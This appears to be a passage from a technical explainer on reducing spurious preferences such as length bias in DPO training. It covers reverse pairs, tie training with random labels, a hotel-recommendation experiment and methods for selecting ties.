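Training on forward pairs alone raised the average answer on IFBench, an instruction-following test, from 1,584 tokens to 5,920. When the reverse pairs were added, the average was 2,565. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model trained only on forward pairs wrote more in order to cover more instructions. The improvement in accuracy is less certain. On IFEval, adding the reverse pairs raised the average from 87.4% to 90.3% in the main run, but only from 87.8% to 88.8% across three training seeds.

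The method leaves out factual and mathematical errors, because no honest prompt makes a false statement true. This excludes the full statement "The capital of Australia is Sydney", but a builder could still use the bare distractor "Sydney" by writing a question that asks for the country's most populous city, with "Sydney" as the chosen response and "Canberra" as the rejected one.

Nobody appears to have tested this on factual questions. The nearest evidence comes from tool calls, where Wang and colleagues wrote new requests for calls containing a wrong value. Adding 51 reverse pairs to 342 forward ones raised accuracy under the new requests from 75.9% to 82.4%.

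### Ties with random labels

Tie training addresses cues that never affect quality, whatever the prompt. Moya and colleagues add pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, and randomly label one response in each pair "chosen". For example, a tie might pair "Canberra" with "The capital of Australia is Canberra". They train on the ties and the other pairs together, using the ordinary DPO loss.

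At the start of training, the pushes from random labels cancel on average, but they no longer do once the model prefers one of the responses. Suppose other pairs have taught it to prefer the bare name, so β · m is 1 in favour of "Canberra". If the coin toss makes "Canberra" the chosen response, the pair has a weight of σ(−1) = 0.27. If the sentence is chosen instead, the weight is σ(1) = 0.73. The pushes against the model's preference are therefore stronger than those in favour of it, until the margin returns to zero.

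The random labels are essential. If the builder always labelled the shorter response as chosen, the ties would teach the model to prefer short answers.

For a log-linear policy, Moya and colleagues prove a limit on the spurious weight that remains. In the simplest case, where the spurious features vary independently and by the same amount, the limit is:

```
spurious weight with ties               α·λ
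─────────────────────────────   ≤   ─────────────────────
spurious weight without ties        α·λ + (1 − α)·τ
```

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training set, λ is the average squared difference in a spurious feature within ordinary pairs, and τ is the same quantity for ties. If ties make up 30% of the set and τ equals λ, at most 70% of the spurious weight remains. If τ is five times λ, at most 32% remains. If τ is five times λ but ties make up only 10% of the set, at most 64% remains.

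The earlier example with content and length shows what this can do. Without ties, β times the weight was about 0.15 for content (a) and 0.27 for length (b). If 30% of the training set consists of ties with five times the average squared length difference, the equations become:

```
0.70·a + 0.14·b = 2 × 0.070
0.14·a + 2.20·b = 2 × 0.105
```

The solution gives weights of about 0.18 for content and 0.08 for length. A right answer that is one unit better in content and one unit shorter now gains 0.10 instead of losing 0.12. The content weight rises because the effect of differences in content is no longer attributed to length.

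This calculation has the same limits as the original theory, but the ties do not have to be exact. In simulations, ties still worked when the two responses differed slightly in quality, as long as their spurious differences were much larger.

### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to recommend one of two invented hotels. A hotel's quality depended on its price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other details were irrelevant, including the building's age, the street number and the number of employees. In the 5,000 ordinary training pairs, these irrelevant details had a correlation of 0.99 with quality.

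To make a tie, they took two hotels of nearly equal quality, gave one the best irrelevant details and the other the worst, and labelled the pair at random. Ties made up 30% of the training set, or about 2,100 ties for 5,000 ordinary pairs. As a control, they made weaker ties in which the irrelevant details still followed the small differences in quality. Each test had 2,000 pairs.

| Training | Details track quality | Details unrelated to quality | Details reversed |
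|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| Weak ties | 91.20% | 81.85% | 76.90% |
| Ties with strong contrast | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

Ties with strong contrast raised accuracy on the reversed test by 22.5 points without lowering it on the original test. They also beat the same number of weak ties by almost 10 points, so the gain did not come just from having more data. But the resulting model still scored about 10 points higher when the irrelevant details tracked quality than when they were unrelated to it, whereas a model that ignored those details should score about the same on all three tests.

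Fewer ties still give much of the benefit. In a separate experiment with five seeds, accuracy on the reversed test rose by 11.4 points when ties made up 10% of the training set and by 22.3 points when they made up 50%.

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO worsened performance on two other tasks, translation and summarisation. They avoided this decline by changing DPO's model of comparisons to allow ties. They also found that ties kept the trained model closer to the reference policy, even with the original DPO loss. We would expect this if ties oppose any margin between their two responses, including a useful one. The hotel experiment measured only the choice of hotel, so it would not have detected damage to other abilities.

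### Finding responses that are equally good

Tie training needs pairs of equally good responses, and the theory does not explain how to find them. This is easier with question datasets, because short responses can be checked against the gold answer to see whether both are right. Correct sampled answers spoilt many pairs on QuALITY. They could be paired with their gold answers as ties, with random labels instead of inverted ones.

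Two correct responses may differ in quality. "Canberra" and a paragraph on why Australia built a new capital both answer the question, but many users would prefer one over the other. If the builder labels this pair a tie, training will weaken the preference for useful explanation along with the preference for length. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests reward models on questions with several equally correct answers. A good reward model should have no strong preference among those answers but rank each above every wrong one. The same test would suit a model trained on ties.

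Existing preference datasets may also contain near-ties that their builders do not use. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), 41.6% of pairs favoured the second response and 36.5% the first. The team excluded the remaining 22%, which had an overall preference of zero, from training. The rating scale offered only degrees of "better", so a zero probably means that the annotators disagreed rather than that they considered the responses equal.

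Moya and colleagues also suggest building ties from answers to other prompts. Two answers to unrelated questions are about equally useless as answers to the Australian question, and they may differ in many spurious features at once. This avoids having to judge whether two good answers are equally good, but the hotel experiment did not test this method.

### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties affect training much more than others, and a tie barely matters if the model has no preference between the two responses. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues therefore choose ties based on what the model has already learned from ordinary DPO.

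One method first trains a model without ties and calculates its margin on every candidate tie. It then keeps the ties with the largest margins in either direction and trains again from the original starting point with these ties included. Under simplifying assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to z · tanh(z/2), where z is β times the margin. A tie with a z of 1 should help about 90 times as much as one with a z of 0.1.

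A method that takes more computation estimates each tie's influence, meaning how much adding it would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. This requires the gradient for each tie and an estimate of the loss's curvature, which determines how much the other pairs counteract the change. Unlike the margin, the influence estimate can detect when a tie with a large margin would push the model in an unhelpful direction.

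The researchers compared both methods with random selection on two tasks, again with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In the first, a version of the hotel task, they made each tie by replacing the better hotel's irrelevant details with those of another hotel. The second task used pairs of safe and unsafe responses, with emojis added so that the safe response usually had more. Each tie paired the safe response with a copy without emojis. The table gives accuracy when the cues were reversed.

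| 500 ties chosen | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| By largest margin | 92.1% | 68.4% |

Choosing ties by margin also reduced the number needed. 300 chosen ties did better than 750 random ones on the hotel task, as did 500 on the emoji task. The advantage shrank as the selection approached the full pool. Choosing by influence gave similar results to choosing by margin on hotels and slightly worse ones on emojis, so the extra computation brought no benefit on these tasks. Both methods require an additional DPO run before selection.

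In these experiments, the researchers controlled the cues and knew that the responses in each tie were at least approximately equal. With natural data, selecting ties by margin could make mistakes in the pool more harmful. Suppose a faulty check accepts "Canberra" and "Sydney" as equally correct answers for the capital of Australia. A model that has learned the capital will have a large margin on this pair, so the method will select it. The random labels will then train the model to be indifferent between the right city and the wrong one. A builder who ranks ties by margin should therefore check the pairs with the largest margins most carefully.
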